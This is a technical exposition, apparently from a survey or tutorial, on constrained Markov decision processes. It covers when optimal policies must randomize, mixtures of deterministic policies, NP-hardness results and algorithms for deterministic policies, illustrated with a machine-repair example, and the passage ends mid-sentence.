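By a standard theorem, a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function, but ε-universality is a stronger condition because it covers every policy and every state. Suppose a policy runs a machine fast below 80 degrees and slow above. A network whose output changes continuously with temperature must pass through intermediate probabilities near 80, so its error in some state is at least 1, out of a possible 2. No family of such networks is therefore ε-universal for a small ε. The proof can be repaired, because it only needs the error to be small on average over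 the states that the approximated policy visits, and a network with a steep switch achieves that.

The usual output layer is a more serious limitation. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most networks for continuous actions output only a mean, and sometimes a variance. If the best policy runs a motor at full speed 40% of the time and stops it otherwise, a normal distribution around a single mean speed cannot represent that policy, however large the network is.

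Even if the family contains a good policy, training may not find it. The convergence result of Paternain and colleagues assumes that the learning algorithm comes within δ of the highest possible Lagrangian for every multiplier, and δ appears in the final error. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) notes that gradient methods may stop at a local maximum and justifies the assumption by their good performance in practice. In the experiment with the two bridges, the gap nearly vanished when a shortest-path algorithm maximized the Lagrangian exactly, but shrank more slowly with a single gradient step per update.

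The theorem also does not guarantee that the policy maximizing the Lagrangian meets the budgets, because it only bounds a value. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, study this problem for supervised learning. They trained a network to predict whether offenders would reoffend, with limits on how much its predictions could depend on gender and race. After the accuracy had settled, the network violated at least one limit in 85% of the iterations they show. But the violations were small and shrank by up to a factor of ten as the network's capacity grew. Consistent with this, they prove that if the network can approximate every function in the relevant class to within ν, the constraint values at the optimal multipliers differ from those of the true solution by at most a constant times √ν.

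That theorem does not carry over to CMDPs because it requires a strongly convex objective, which gives the Lagrangian a single minimizer, and the objective of a CMDP is linear in the occupancy measure. For the machine at λ = 4, "always fast" and "always slow" both minimize the Lagrangian, so even a perfect network could return "always fast", which uses twice the budget. One remedy is to add a small bonus, τ times the entropy (randomness) of the action choice. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) shows that this lowers the reward by at most τ times the policy's entropy plus λ times any unused budget.

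The zero gap over all policies still helps bound how far a trained network's policy can exceed the budget. Suppose the policy earns s less than R* and exceeds the budget by v. Strong duality gives s ≥ −λ*v, because each extra unit of budget is worth at most λ*. If s + Cv ≤ ζ for some C ≥ 2λ*, then v ≤ 2ζ/C. For the machine, C = 8 and ζ = 0.08 give an overshoot of at most 0.02. *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* uses a lemma of this kind, so it does not require strong duality over the policies the network can represent.

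The dual value computed with a trained network is not a safe upper bound on what other policies could earn. The network family may not contain the best response, or training may not find it, and either error lowers the computed value. If a larger network earns more within the same budget, the smaller one was probably too coarse. If results vary between random starting weights, training is the likelier cause of the lost reward. On a problem small enough for a table, the linear program gives R*, and comparing it with the network's reward shows how much is lost.

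## Why an optimal policy may have to randomize

For the machine with γ = 0.8 and a repair budget of 1/7, always running fast exceeds the budget and always running slow leaves some of it unused. The optimum uses the budget exactly, which neither deterministic policy does, so a stationary policy must randomize to be optimal.

The same is true of nearly every budget that has an effect, in any finite model with one budget. If every reduction of the budget would lower the optimal reward, then every optimal policy uses the budget exactly, since a policy that used less would still be feasible under a slightly smaller budget. A finite model has finitely many deterministic policies, and so finitely many costs that such policies can have. Unless the budget equals one of these costs, no deterministic policy is optimal.

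### Without budgets, the corners are deterministic policies

The flow constraints alone define a polytope of occupancy measures x. In a discounted model, the corners of this polytope, the points that are not mixtures of two other points in it, are exactly the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies.

A deterministic policy gives a corner. Suppose its occupancy measure x is a mixture of two points y and z of the polytope. Since y and z have no negative entries, both are zero wherever x is zero. In every state that the policy reaches, all of y's weight is therefore on the action that the policy takes. The policy recovered from y is then the same deterministic policy, which has only one occupancy measure, so y = x, and likewise z = x.

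For the converse, suppose x has more positive entries than there are equations in which those entries appear. Then some non-zero vector h is zero wherever x is zero and satisfies the same equations with zeros on the right-hand side. For a small enough ε > 0, both x + εh and x − εh are non-negative and satisfy the flow constraints. Since x is halfway between them, it is not a corner.

There is one flow equation per state, but the equation of a state that the process never visits contains no positive entry, because nothing flows into that state. A corner therefore has at most as many positive entries as there are visited states. Each visited state needs at least one positive entry, so it has exactly one, and the policy takes a single action there.

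A linear function on a polytope attains its maximum at a corner, which is why an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. A budget constraint can cut an edge of the polytope and create a new corner there, which corresponds to a randomized policy. This happens in the machine example, where the polytope is a single edge.

### At most one extra action per budget

Each budget that the solution uses up adds one equation to the count. A budget that is not used up adds none, because a small enough step in either direction still satisfies it. With n budgets, a corner of the remaining set therefore has at most n more positive entries than visited states, and so at most S + n positive entries in a model with S states.

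With n budgets, some optimal policy uses at most n extra actions in total across the states it visits, where the extra actions in a state are those beyond the first. With two budgets, such a policy may randomize between two actions in each of two states, or among three actions in one state, and it is deterministic everywhere else. The count has to be over visited states, because a limit of S + n on the total number of actions used would allow a policy that visits few states to randomize among many actions in them.

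Suppose the operator also has a choice in Repair. "Replace" fits a new part, and the machine is Working again at the next step. "Patch" uses no part but succeeds with probability 1/2; otherwise the machine stays in Repair for another step. The machine starts in Working, and γ is 0.8. This gives the following discounted shares.

| Policy | Fast | Slow | Replace | Patch | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
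| Always fast, always replace | 5/7 | 0 | 2/7 | 0 | 15/7 |
| Always fast, always patch | 3/5 | 0 | 0 | 2/5 | 9/5 |
| Always slow | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These are the three corners of a triangle. Every policy earns 1, plus twice the share of time it spends in Repair, plus twice the share it spends replacing parts. If the operator limits Repair to 1/5 of the time, the optimal policy always replaces parts when in Repair and runs fast with probability 5/8. It earns 1.8 and uses one more action than a deterministic policy.

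Because parts are scarce, a second budget lets the operator spend at most 1/10 of the time replacing them. The reward rises with both budgeted shares, so the optimum uses both budgets in full. The optimal shares of time are 2/5 fast, 2/5 slow, 1/10 replace and 1/10 patch, for a reward of 1.6. The operator runs fast with probability 1/2 in Working and replaces with probability 1/2 in Repair. This is the only optimal stationary policy, so the bound of two extra actions is tight here.

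The bound applies to corner solutions of the linear program. The simplex method returns a corner, but an interior-point method may stop in the middle of a set of equally good solutions, and the recovered policy can then randomize in many more states than necessary. Most solvers have an option, usually called crossover, that moves such a solution to a corner.

### From one constraint to countably many states

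Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, treated the long-run average criterion with one budget, finitely many states and a compact set of actions. They assumed that some state is reachable from every other state under every deterministic policy. Their argument uses the Lagrange multiplier on the cost instead of the linear program. As the multiplier rises, the cost of the best deterministic policy falls, possibly in jumps. If the cost jumps across the budget at some value of the multiplier, two deterministic policies are optimal at that value, one with cost above the budget and one with cost at or below it. The decision-maker tosses a biased coin at every step to choose which of the two to follow. The long-run cost changes continuously with the bias of the coin, so some bias meets the budget exactly.

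Beutler and Ross warn in a footnote that the long-run cost is not a linear function of the coin's bias. Interpolating between the costs of the two policies therefore does not give the right bias, just as averaging action probabilities gave the wrong answer for the discounted machine.

The footnote also mentions that two policies can have the same average reward while a policy that tosses a coin between them at every step earns less. Suppose a driver leaves a depot by a north road or a south road and then returns. Under policy N, the driver takes the north road and works there, earning 1 per trip, but would idle on the south road. Policy S is the reverse, and also earns 1 per trip. If the driver tosses a fair coin at every step, then on either road there is an even chance of following the policy that idles there, so the driver earns only 1/2 per trip on average. Tossing a coin at every step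 is safe only if both policies choose well in every state, including the states they never reach. In the proof by Beutler and Ross they do, because both satisfy the dynamic programming equation everywhere.

Their coin-tossing policy may randomize in every state where the two policies differ. In a note added in proof, they report that randomizing between two actions in a single state is enough. Ross (1989), in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, extended this to n average-cost budgets in unichain models. A linear program finds an optimal stationary policy that uses at most n actions beyond one per state, so it randomizes in at most n states. *Ergodic control of Markov chains with constraints* (1994) proves the same bound for countably many states under very general conditions.

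These average-cost results cover only stationary policies, so they do not establish whether an optimal policy must randomize in multichain models, where it may have to change with time.

Discounting removes this difficulty. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, proved the bound of n extra actions for countably many states, compact action sets, continuous transition probabilities and upper semicontinuous rewards (roughly, rewards that can't drop suddenly in the limit). They also pointed out that a stationary policy with a single extra action may still have to randomize infinitely often, each time the process returns to the state concerned. They proved that another optimal policy avoids this by becoming deterministic and stationary from some step onward. Before that step it may depend on time, and randomization adds at most n actions in total, counted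 over all steps and states.

For the machine with a budget of 1/7, such a policy runs fast whenever the machine is Working at the first two steps, runs fast with probability 45/56 if it is Working at the third, and runs slow for ever after that. The share of fast running is

0.2 × (1 + 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.64 × 3/4 × 45/56) = 5/14,

where 1/2 and 3/4 are the probabilities that the machine is Working at the second and third steps. This equals the share in the linear program's solution, so the reward and the repair cost are also the same.

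Randomization can be unnecessary when the state itself is random enough. If no single state ever has positive probability, as with a continuously distributed temperature, then for any policy, some deterministic policy performs equally well. *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2025) restates and extends this theorem.

### One draw before the start

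The operator of the original machine can also randomize once, by tossing a fair coin before the start to choose between always running fast and always running slow. This gives the same expected reward and repair share as running fast with probability 5/12 at every Working step.

The single toss makes the runs vary much more, as it does under the average criterion. Half of them have an expected repair cost of 2/7, and in the other half the machine never breaks down. The table also includes the policy that stops randomizing after the third step. The table's third column gives the standard deviation of a run's discounted repair cost.

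| Policy | When the operator randomizes | Spread between runs | Share of Repair in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast with probability 5/12 | at every Working step | 0.087 | 5/29 in practically every run |
| Always fast or always slow, each with probability 1/2 | once, before the start | 0.154 | 1/3 in half the runs, 0 in the rest |
| Fast twice, then 45/56, then slow | at most once, at the third step | 0.079 | 0 in every run |

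All three policies are optimal, because every policy for this machine earns 1 plus four times its expected repair share. The discounted problem does not distinguish them, so someone who cares about the spread between runs or about the distant future needs another criterion to choose among them.

A single random choice between "always fast" and "always slow" cannot reproduce the runs of the 5/12 policy, in which the speed changes from step to step. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, cite an example with two deterministic policies that makes the same point. A policy that randomizes at every step is always a mixture of deterministic rules if those rules may depend on the time or the history, because all the draws could be made in advance. A mixture of deterministic rules that depend only on the state can always match the policy's expected sums,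 which determine the reward and the costs, but it may not reproduce the distribution of the policy's runs.

With n budgets, a mixture of at most n + 1 deterministic policies is optimal. For a finite discounted model, this follows from a linear program whose unknowns are the weights of the deterministic policies. Reward and costs are linear in the weights, and the conditions are the n budgets plus one equation that makes the weights sum to one. By the same count as before, a corner of this program has at most n + 1 positive weights.

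Piunovskiy and Zhang extend the result to total-cost problems in which some policies never end. They prove that every corner of the set of *finite* occupancy measures belongs to a deterministic policy, without further conditions on the model. An optimal mixture of n + 1 deterministic policies then exists if all costs are non-negative, actions and transitions satisfy the usual compactness and continuity conditions, some feasible policy has a finite value, and every policy with an infinite expected lifetime makes the objective or a constrained cost infinite. *Optimal policies for constrained average-cost Markov decision processes* (González Hernández and Villarreal, 2009) obtains the same number, n + 1, under mild conditions for the average criterion with general state and action spaces.

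Piunovskiy and Zhang give an example of an optimal policy that is not a mixture of this kind. A process moves from its start to state 1 or state 2, each with probability 1/2. In state 1 the controller can wait or move on to state 2, and in state 2 the controller can choose an action that ends the process with probability 1/2 at each step. Each step in either state costs 1, the budget is 3, and the objective is constant, so every feasible policy is optimal. A deterministic policy that ends the process has an expected cost of 5/2, and every other deterministic policy has an infinite cost. If the controller waits in state 1 with probability 1/2 at each step, the process spends two steps there on average when it reaches that state, and the total expected cost is 3. No mixture of the deterministic policies has this cost. This cannot happen in a finite discounted model, because every occupancy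 measure is a mixture of the corners.

### When the budgets overlap

The number n + 1 can be too high if some budgets partly repeat others. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (Sun and Pappas, 2026) studies sensors that report on several randomly changing sources to a distant receiver. At each step, a scheduler picks one source and one sensor that can observe it, or stays idle. The aim is to minimize the long-run average cost of acting on wrong estimates. One budget limits how often the sensors transmit in total, and each of the K sensors has its own.

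That makes K + 1 budgets, so the usual bound is K + 2 deterministic policies. But only one sensor can transmit at a time, so the total frequency of transmission is the sum of the individual frequencies, and the K + 1 cost functions span only K dimensions. Sun and Pappas prove that K + 1 policies are enough. More generally, if the cost functions of the budgets that bind at the optimum span r dimensions, r + 1 policies suffice. Counting the weights gives the same number, since a budget whose equation follows from the others does not restrict the solution further. For example, an operator who limits both the repair time and a repair bill proportional to it has two budgets but needs at most two deterministic policies, instead of the usual three.

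A deterministic scheduler may never update a certain source, whose estimate then stays frozen, so one policy can have several recurrent classes with different average costs. Each component of the mixture is therefore a deterministic policy together with one of its recurrent classes. The scheduler draws a component once at the start and steers the system into its class, which is possible from any state in this model. The steps this takes do not affect the long-run averages.

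Sun and Pappas also solved a 729-state instance with two sensors and three sources. As they raised the penalty on transmitting, the best deterministic policy's transmission frequency fell in steps. The overall budget of 0.5 lay between two of these levels, so no deterministic policy that was optimal for some penalty met the budget exactly, and the optimum had to randomize. They present this instance as representative and do not estimate how often a budget falls between levels, but the argument from the finite list of costs suggests this is the normal case.

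### Mixing simple rules in a large problem

A single draw has a practical advantage when the deterministic policies have a compact form. In a multi-armed bandit, the decision-maker faces several Markov chains and plays one at each step. The chain played earns a reward and moves, while the others stay where they are. Without budgets, it is optimal to use a priority rule, which ranks all the states of all the chains and always plays the chain whose current state ranks highest. Ten chains with ten states each have ten billion joint states, but a priority rule for them needs only 100 ranks.

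Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2012), in *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints*, show that with n constraints linking the chains, an optimal policy draws one of at most n + 1 priority rules at random at the start and follows it throughout. Each rule is optimal for an unconstrained bandit with particular prices on the constraints. Their algorithm builds the mixture by column generation. It starts with a few rules, solves a small linear program for their weights, uses the resulting prices to find a better rule, and repeats. A stationary policy that randomized during the process would have the same expected reward and costs, but it would need a table of action probabilities for the joint states, which priority rules avoid. The theorem assumes that the decision-maker maximizes expected reward, so it does not cover the exponential utility functions, which express an attitude to risk, that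 the paper also treats.

### Splitting a randomized policy

One usually solves the linear program first and gets a stationary policy that randomizes at every visit to certain states. Splitting turns this policy into a mixture with the same occupancy measure. This is always possible in discounted models, and *Splitting randomized stationary policies in total-reward Markov decision processes* (Feinberg and Rothblum, 2012) gives conditions under which it is possible for total rewards.

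Start with a single state u, and let x be the occupancy measure of a stationary policy π that visits u. For each action a that π uses in u, let x^a be the occupancy measure of the policy that always takes a in u and otherwise agrees with π. The weight of that policy in the mixture is

w(a) = x(u,a) / x^a(u),

that is, the time π spends on a in u, divided by the time the new policy spends in u altogether. Denardo and colleagues simplified an earlier formula of Altman's to obtain this one, and showed that these are the only weights that work.

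For the machine, π runs fast with probability 5/12, so x(fast) = 5/14 and x(slow) = 1/2. The machine is in Working 5/7 of the time if it always runs fast, and all of the time if it always runs slow. The weights are therefore (5/14)/(5/7) = 1/2 and (1/2)/1 = 1/2, as with the fair coin. The probabilities 5/12 and 1/2 differ because a machine that always runs fast is in Working less of the time, so its speed is chosen less often.

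To prove the formula, let m be the sum of the measures x^a, each weighted by w(a), and let W be the sum of the weights. By the choice of the weights, m and x agree on every action in u. In every other state, both divide the time between actions as π does. Therefore m satisfies the same flow constraints as x, except that the starting term is W times as large. The difference m − x satisfies them with a starting term W − 1 times as large, and the only such solution is (W − 1)x. But m − x is zero in u and x is not, so W = 1 and m = x.

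If a policy randomizes in several states, one could split it at each state in turn, but the number of policies would multiply. Denardo and colleagues give an algorithm that needs only one more policy than the number of extra actions. It subtracts as much of one deterministic policy's occupancy as possible from the occupancy measure, changes the action in a state where the current action has no occupancy left, and repeats.

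If the operator runs fast with probability 1/2 and replaces parts with probability 1/2, the shares to divide up are 2/5 fast, 2/5 slow, 1/10 replace and 1/10 patch.

1. Begin with "always fast, always replace", which has shares of 5/7 and 2/7. The fast running would allow a weight of (2/5)/(5/7) = 0.56, but the replacing allows only (1/10)/(2/7) = 0.35. Give the policy a weight of 0.35. This uses up all the replacing and leaves 0.15 of fast running.
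2. Change the action in Repair to "patch". Always running fast and patching has shares of 3/5 and 2/5, so the remaining fast running allows a weight of 0.15/(3/5) = 0.25. This uses up the patching as well.
3. Change the action in Working to "slow". The last policy gets the remaining weight of 0.40, which accounts for all the slow running.

The mixture has a reward of 0.35 × 15/7 + 0.25 × 9/5 + 0.40 = 1.6, as expected. Tossing one fair coin per state before the start and following the results throughout would instead give weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, a repair share of 0.171 rather than 0.2, and a reward of about 1.49.

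Each policy in the algorithm's list differs from the next in exactly one state. The operator can therefore store one complete policy and a short list of changes, which is useful if there are thousands of states and only a few budgets. The list can start with any deterministic policy that uses only actions the original policy uses.

Some of the weights may be zero. Suppose a company sends a worker to one of two sites, each with probability 1/2. The worker stays there for good and at each step uses method A or method B, each with probability 1/2. There are two extra actions, so the list has three policies. An equal mixture of "A at both sites" and "B at both sites" already gives the right shares, and the policy between them on the list, with A at one site and B at the other, must have weight zero. Denardo and colleagues use a model of this form to show that a list cannot always have both all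 positive weights and consecutive policies that differ in only one state.

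## What to do when randomization is not acceptable

The linear program may yield an optimal policy that randomizes, which some applications do not allow. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári imagines a website where a die decides what each customer sees. Customers would ask who is responsible for the choice, why it was made and whether it can be reproduced. Storing the seed of a pseudorandom generator makes the choice reproducible, but it does not explain why two customers in the same situation got different treatment. Schmalz and Trevizan, in *Finding Optimal Deterministic Policies for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, add that random choices can be unethical in medicine, that aviation rules may forbid them, and that agents who randomize are hard to coordinate.

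Their example of a trip from A to B, which may use at most 5 units of fuel and 5 of time in expectation, gives another reason.

| Speed | Money | Fuel | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Medium | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fast | 5 | 9 | 2 |

The policy with the lowest expected cost, 2.6, goes slow with probability 0.6 and fast otherwise. Under this policy every trip breaks one of the limits, since a slow trip takes too long and a fast one burns too much fuel. Going at medium speed has a cost of 7 but keeps every trip within both limits, and many users would accept the higher cost.

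Other settings call for randomness. Random assignment makes a clinical trial's comparison credible, so the design of Baas and colleagues randomizes every assignment. A robot swarm can spread itself over an area without communication if each robot moves at random with the right probabilities. Randomizing can also be fairer. If two patients have equal claims to one bed, a lottery treats them alike, while a fixed rule must prefer one on arbitrary grounds.

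Some people object only to repeated randomization and would accept a single recorded draw. *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, 2016) describes a driver who may fail with probability at most 1%. Path A costs 20 and fails with probability 0.5%, while path B costs 10 and fails with probability 1.5%. Choosing the path by a fair coin toss before setting out gives an average cost of 15 and meets the limit exactly. The saving of 5 over path A equals the duality gap of the problem without the coin.

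### Why deterministic policies are hard to find

The linear program finds the best randomized policy in polynomial time. If even one random draw is unacceptable, the policy must be deterministic, and finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for every instance would also solve a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Feinberg proved this hardness result in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000). The Hamiltonian cycle in the title is a round trip through a network of one-way roads that visits every town exactly once, and deciding whether a network has one is a classic hard problem.

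Szepesvári's version of the proof turns the network into an MDP. The towns are the states, the roads out of a town are its actions, and the process starts in one particular town. Count 1 for each departure from that town, discounted with γ = 1/2. A deterministic policy always takes the same road out of a town, so the traveller either never comes back, for a total of 1, or comes back every m steps, for a total of

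1 + γ^m + γ^{2m} + … = 1/(1−γ^m).

With four towns, the total is 4/3 if the traveller returns every two steps, 8/7 for three steps and 16/15 for four. Suppose one budget requires the total to be at most 16/15 and another requires it to be at least 16/15, written as an upper limit on the negative of the total. A deterministic policy meets both budgets only if it returns every four steps. It must visit all four towns on the way, because if it visited one twice it would repeat the same loop forever and never return. Deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the budgets is therefore equivalent to deciding whether the network has a Hamiltonian cycle.

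Randomized policies avoid this difficulty because they can reach the required total in other ways. If the network has a loop of three towns and a road that never leads back, a single draw that picks the loop with probability 7/15 and the other road otherwise gives an expected total of exactly 16/15.

The proof uses two budgets. With a single budget, checking feasibility is easy, because minimizing one cost is an ordinary MDP problem. Finding the best deterministic policy is still hard, because the proof can be adapted by keeping the upper limit of 16/15 and maximizing the same count. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs* (2021) proves a similar result for a controller that maximizes the probability of reaching a target under a limit on discounted cost. *Hamiltonian Cycles and Subsets of Discounted Occupational Measures* uses the connection in the other direction, looking for Hamiltonian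 cycles among the corners of a polytope of occupancy measures.

### Several discount factors

Feinberg's paper also covers "weighted" problems, which combine sums with different discount factors. In these problems, even randomized stationary policies are hard to find. Szepesvári states the theorem as the hardness of checking feasibility with m states and 2m−1 constraints that have distinct discount factors, but doesn't name a class of policies. According to Feinberg's abstract, the result concerns stationary policies. Feinberg lists deterministic policies as a separate case, so "stationary" must allow randomization there.

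The network shows why randomization becomes less useful with more discount factors. For a stationary policy on m towns, the discounted number of departures from the starting town is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, with degrees at most m−1 and m. If this ratio equals 1/(1−γ^m) at 2m−1 distinct positive discount factors, multiplying out gives two polynomials of degree at most 2m−1 that agree at those points and at γ = 0, so they are identical. The traveller must then return to the start after exactly m steps in every run. If a run visited a town twice on the way, another run could skip the loop and return early, so no town repeats and the network has a Hamiltonian cycle. Each equality requires two budget constraints, but the trick that worked for one discount factor no longer works.

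Considering only stationary policies does limit what can be achieved in these problems. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves that, if a feasible policy exists, some optimal policy has the same form as the Feinberg–Shwartz policy for a single discount factor. Such a policy is deterministic and stationary from some step onward.

### Integer programming

NP-hardness is a statement about the worst case, and software for integer programs often solves instances of useful size. Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, turned the search for the best deterministic policy into a mixed integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. It adds a variable Δ(s,a) for every state-action pair, which is 1 if the policy may take the action and 0 if not:

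Σ_a Δ(s,a) ≤ 1 for every state s,

x(s,a) ≤ M·Δ(s,a) and Δ(s,a) ∈ {0,1} for every pair (s,a).

The constant M must be at least as large as any occupancy. Normalized discounted occupancies sum to one, so M = 1 is enough. Dolgov and Durfee's method also handles several discount factors. Each factor needs its own occupancies, but all the factors can share the Δ variables, which fully describe a deterministic policy.

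For the machine with γ = 0.8 and a repair budget of 1/7, a solver would first ignore the whole-number condition and find the randomized optimum of 11/7, with Δ = 1/2 for both speeds. It would then try each speed on its own and return the always-slow policy, which earns 1. In a large model, the number of such cases can double with every state, and a good first bound keeps the search short. The bound of 11/7 is poor here because the duality gap for deterministic policies is large.

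Choosing M is harder without discounting. Schmalz and Trevizan study problems that end at a goal, where x(s,a) is an expected number of visits and may be large. If M is too small, the program can exclude the best policy or become infeasible. If M is a million, a solver that accepts Δ = 0.000001 as zero still allows an occupancy of 1, so the supposedly deterministic policy can randomize. They prove that M = p^(−n) is always large enough, where p is the smallest positive transition probability and n is the number of states other than goals. For p = 0.1 and 20 such states, that is 10^20, which is too large to use in practice.

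They suggest starting with a small M and multiplying it until the program has a solution. That solution's cost, divided by the smallest cost of any action, is a valid M for a second and final run. If the problem is infeasible, the procedure never stops. Many solvers also accept a constraint that at most one variable in a group may be non-zero, which removes the need for M. Their algorithm adds states only as the search needs them, and in their experiments it beat all other planners on problems whose constraints are hard to satisfy together.

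Integer variables can also represent equipment that an agent must own before it can act at all, even if it rarely uses that equipment. Dolgov and Durfee (2006), in *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences*, used integer variables to divide such resources among many agents. They report solving problems within minutes where a direct method would have to list up to 2^100 bundles of resources.

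### Deterministic rules that change with time

The always-slow policy earns 1, but an operator can earn more without randomizing by letting the action depend on time. Running slow for four steps and fast from then on gives a repair share of γ⁴ × 2/7 ≈ 0.117, within the budget of 1/7 ≈ 0.143. Every policy for this machine earns 1 plus four times its repair share, so this one earns 1 + 4 × 0.117 ≈ 1.468. Switching to fast after only three steps would give a repair share of 0.146, just over the budget.

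Reversing the order does better. In the table, a "decision" is a step at which the machine is Working, so steps in Repair don't count.

| Rule | Repair share | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 0 | 1 |
| Slow for four steps, then always fast | 0.117 | 1.468 |
| Fast for the first two decisions, then always slow | 0.138 | 1.550 |
| Slow for three decisions, fast for seven, slow for two, then always fast | 0.141 | 1.564 |
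| Fast with probability 5/12 | 0.143 | 1.571 |

The third rule is probably the best choice. It gives up about 1% of the optimum, needs a counter that goes up to two, and keeps the machine from ever breaking again. The second and fourth rules postpone the damage, so the machine eventually spends a third of its time in Repair.

A deterministic rule that tracks the remaining repair budget matches the randomized optimum. Let b be the repair share that the rest of the run may still use, measured on the normalized scale from the current decision. It starts at 1/7. If b is at most 8/35, the operator runs slow and replaces b by b/0.8. Otherwise the operator runs fast and replaces b by (b − 0.08)/0.72, whether or not the machine breaks. These updates keep b between 0 and 2/7, and discounting shrinks the weight of any remaining budget to zero. The rule therefore uses the budget exactly and earns 11/7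 without randomizing.

This works because later steps have enough weight to offset any earlier choice, which for this machine requires γ of at least 0.562. With γ = 0.5, running slow at the first step gives a repair share of at most 0.1 and running fast gives at least 0.125, so no deterministic rule can reach a share between the two. If the budget is 0.12, the best deterministic rule of any kind earns 1.70, against 1.84 with randomization.

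If a single coin toss is acceptable, one option is the Feinberg–Shwartz policy for this machine, which randomizes at most once in a run. *Sensitivity analysis and optimal ultimately stationary deterministic policies* (2010) improves Feinberg and Shwartz's algorithm by tracking how the optimal randomized policy changes with the budget.

### Approximation with a guarantee

Finding the best time-dependent deterministic policy is hard in general too. Suppose the decision-maker is offered one item at each step, with a value and a weight, and can take it or leave it. Maximizing the total value under a limit on total weight is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. The knapsack problem has good approximations, and McMahan (2024) extends them to finite-horizon CMDPs in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*.

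The machine's rule kept track of the budget left to spend. McMahan's algorithm keeps track of the reward still to be earned. The planner enters each state s with a demand v, chooses an action a, and sets a new demand v(s′) for each possible next state so that

r(s,a) + Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) v(s′) ≥ v.

It takes the lowest-cost choice that satisfies this. The highest starting demand whose cost is within the budget is then the best reward any deterministic policy can earn, including policies that use the whole history.

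The number of possible demands can be very large, so the algorithm rounds them down to a grid. Splitting a demand over the next states is a knapsack problem, which the algorithm solves one state at a time, rounding again at each step. Because it rounds only rewards and not costs, the resulting policy satisfies the budget constraint exactly and earns at most ε less than the best deterministic policy. If no policy is feasible, the algorithm reports that.

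The running time grows as H⁷S⁵A(r_max/ε)³, where r_max is the largest reward in absolute value. With 10 steps, 10 states, 2 actions, r_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 2 × 10¹⁵ operations before any constant factor. McMahan describes a faster variant, but the result is more useful as an answer to a theoretical question that had been open for nearly 25 years than as a practical method. I expect an integer program to be faster for a model of this size.

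The guarantee is relative to the best deterministic policy, so the loss from giving up randomization comes on top of ε. It also requires that rewards not be too large, or that they be non-negative if ε is a percentage. Most importantly, the method handles only one budget, because with two budgets even finding a feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard.

The same algorithm covers two stricter kinds of limit, one on the total cost of every run and one on the running total at every step of every run. The second kind suits a car that must never run out of fuel. An earlier paper by McMahan and Zhu, *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), makes the opposite trade for such limits. Its policies earn the optimal reward but may exceed the budget by ε, which is acceptable for money but much less so for fuel.

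### When the state is random enough

In some models a deterministic policy can perform as well as a randomized one, because variation in the state can replace the coin flip. Suppose the machine's display also shows a temperature that varies continuously and has no effect on anything. An operator who runs fast whenever the reading falls in the lowest 5/12 of its distribution gets exactly the same results as the randomized policy.

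A deterministic policy can use the state in place of a coin flip, even when the state affects the reward. Suppose patients arrive with a severity u, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and treating a patient brings a benefit of u. A policy that treats each patient with probability 1/2 treats half of them on average and brings an average benefit of 1/4 per arriving patient. A policy that treats exactly those with u between 1/4 and 3/4 also treats half on average and brings the same benefit. Treating those with u above 1/2 instead uses as many treatments and raises the average benefit to 3/8.

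Both examples need a model without atoms, in which no single state ever has positive probability. Replacing randomization is harder in a process with many steps, because each choice affects later states. Feinberg and Piunovskiy proved that a deterministic stationary policy can still replace randomization in any atomless model with bounded rewards and costs that is discounted or, more generally, uniformly absorbing.

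In October 2025, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau gave a new proof of the theorem for more general state spaces and asked what remains true when there are atoms. Their answer uses "chattering" policies, a term from optimal control. A chattering policy of order k picks one of k deterministic stationary rules at random at every step, with probabilities that may depend on the current state. A mixture policy draws only once and keeps the result. In a uniformly absorbing model with d criteria, counting the reward and the costs, some chattering policy of order d+1 matches any given policy on all d totals.

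Their proof uses the corners of the set of occupancy measures that give a prescribed list of totals. Every corner is the occupancy measure of a chattering policy of order d+1. In an atomless model, every corner comes from a deterministic policy, whereas in a finite model a budget can create corners that require randomization.

When a computer divides a continuous state into cells, each cell can have positive probability, so the state distribution has atoms again. With 100 equally likely temperature readings, the operator can set the probability of running fast only in steps of 1%, and the loss is as small as it was for a network with such steps. Whether a rule based on temperature satisfies people who object to randomization depends on their reason. The rule is reproducible and easy to audit, but if temperature is irrelevant to the decision, it treats similar cases as arbitrarily as a coin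 flip would.

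## Why the optimal policy depends on the starting state

The flow constraints contain the starting distribution μ, so the linear program finds a policy that is optimal for that distribution. In an ordinary MDP, the equation for a state's optimal value takes the maximum over the actions available there and does not involve μ, so a policy that takes the best action in every state is optimal from every starting state. Dolgov and Durfee call such a policy uniformly optimal and note that constrained problems generally have none.

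Suppose the machine has γ = 0.8 and a normalized repair budget of 1/7. For simplicity, this section omits the factor 1−γ, so a repair at the first step counts as 1 and the budget is (1/7)/0.2 = 5/7. If the machine starts in Working, the optimal stationary policy runs it fast with probability 5/12. If it starts in Repair, the first step alone exceeds the budget, so no policy is feasible.

Between these two cases, suppose the machine starts in Repair with probability m. The linear program then gives

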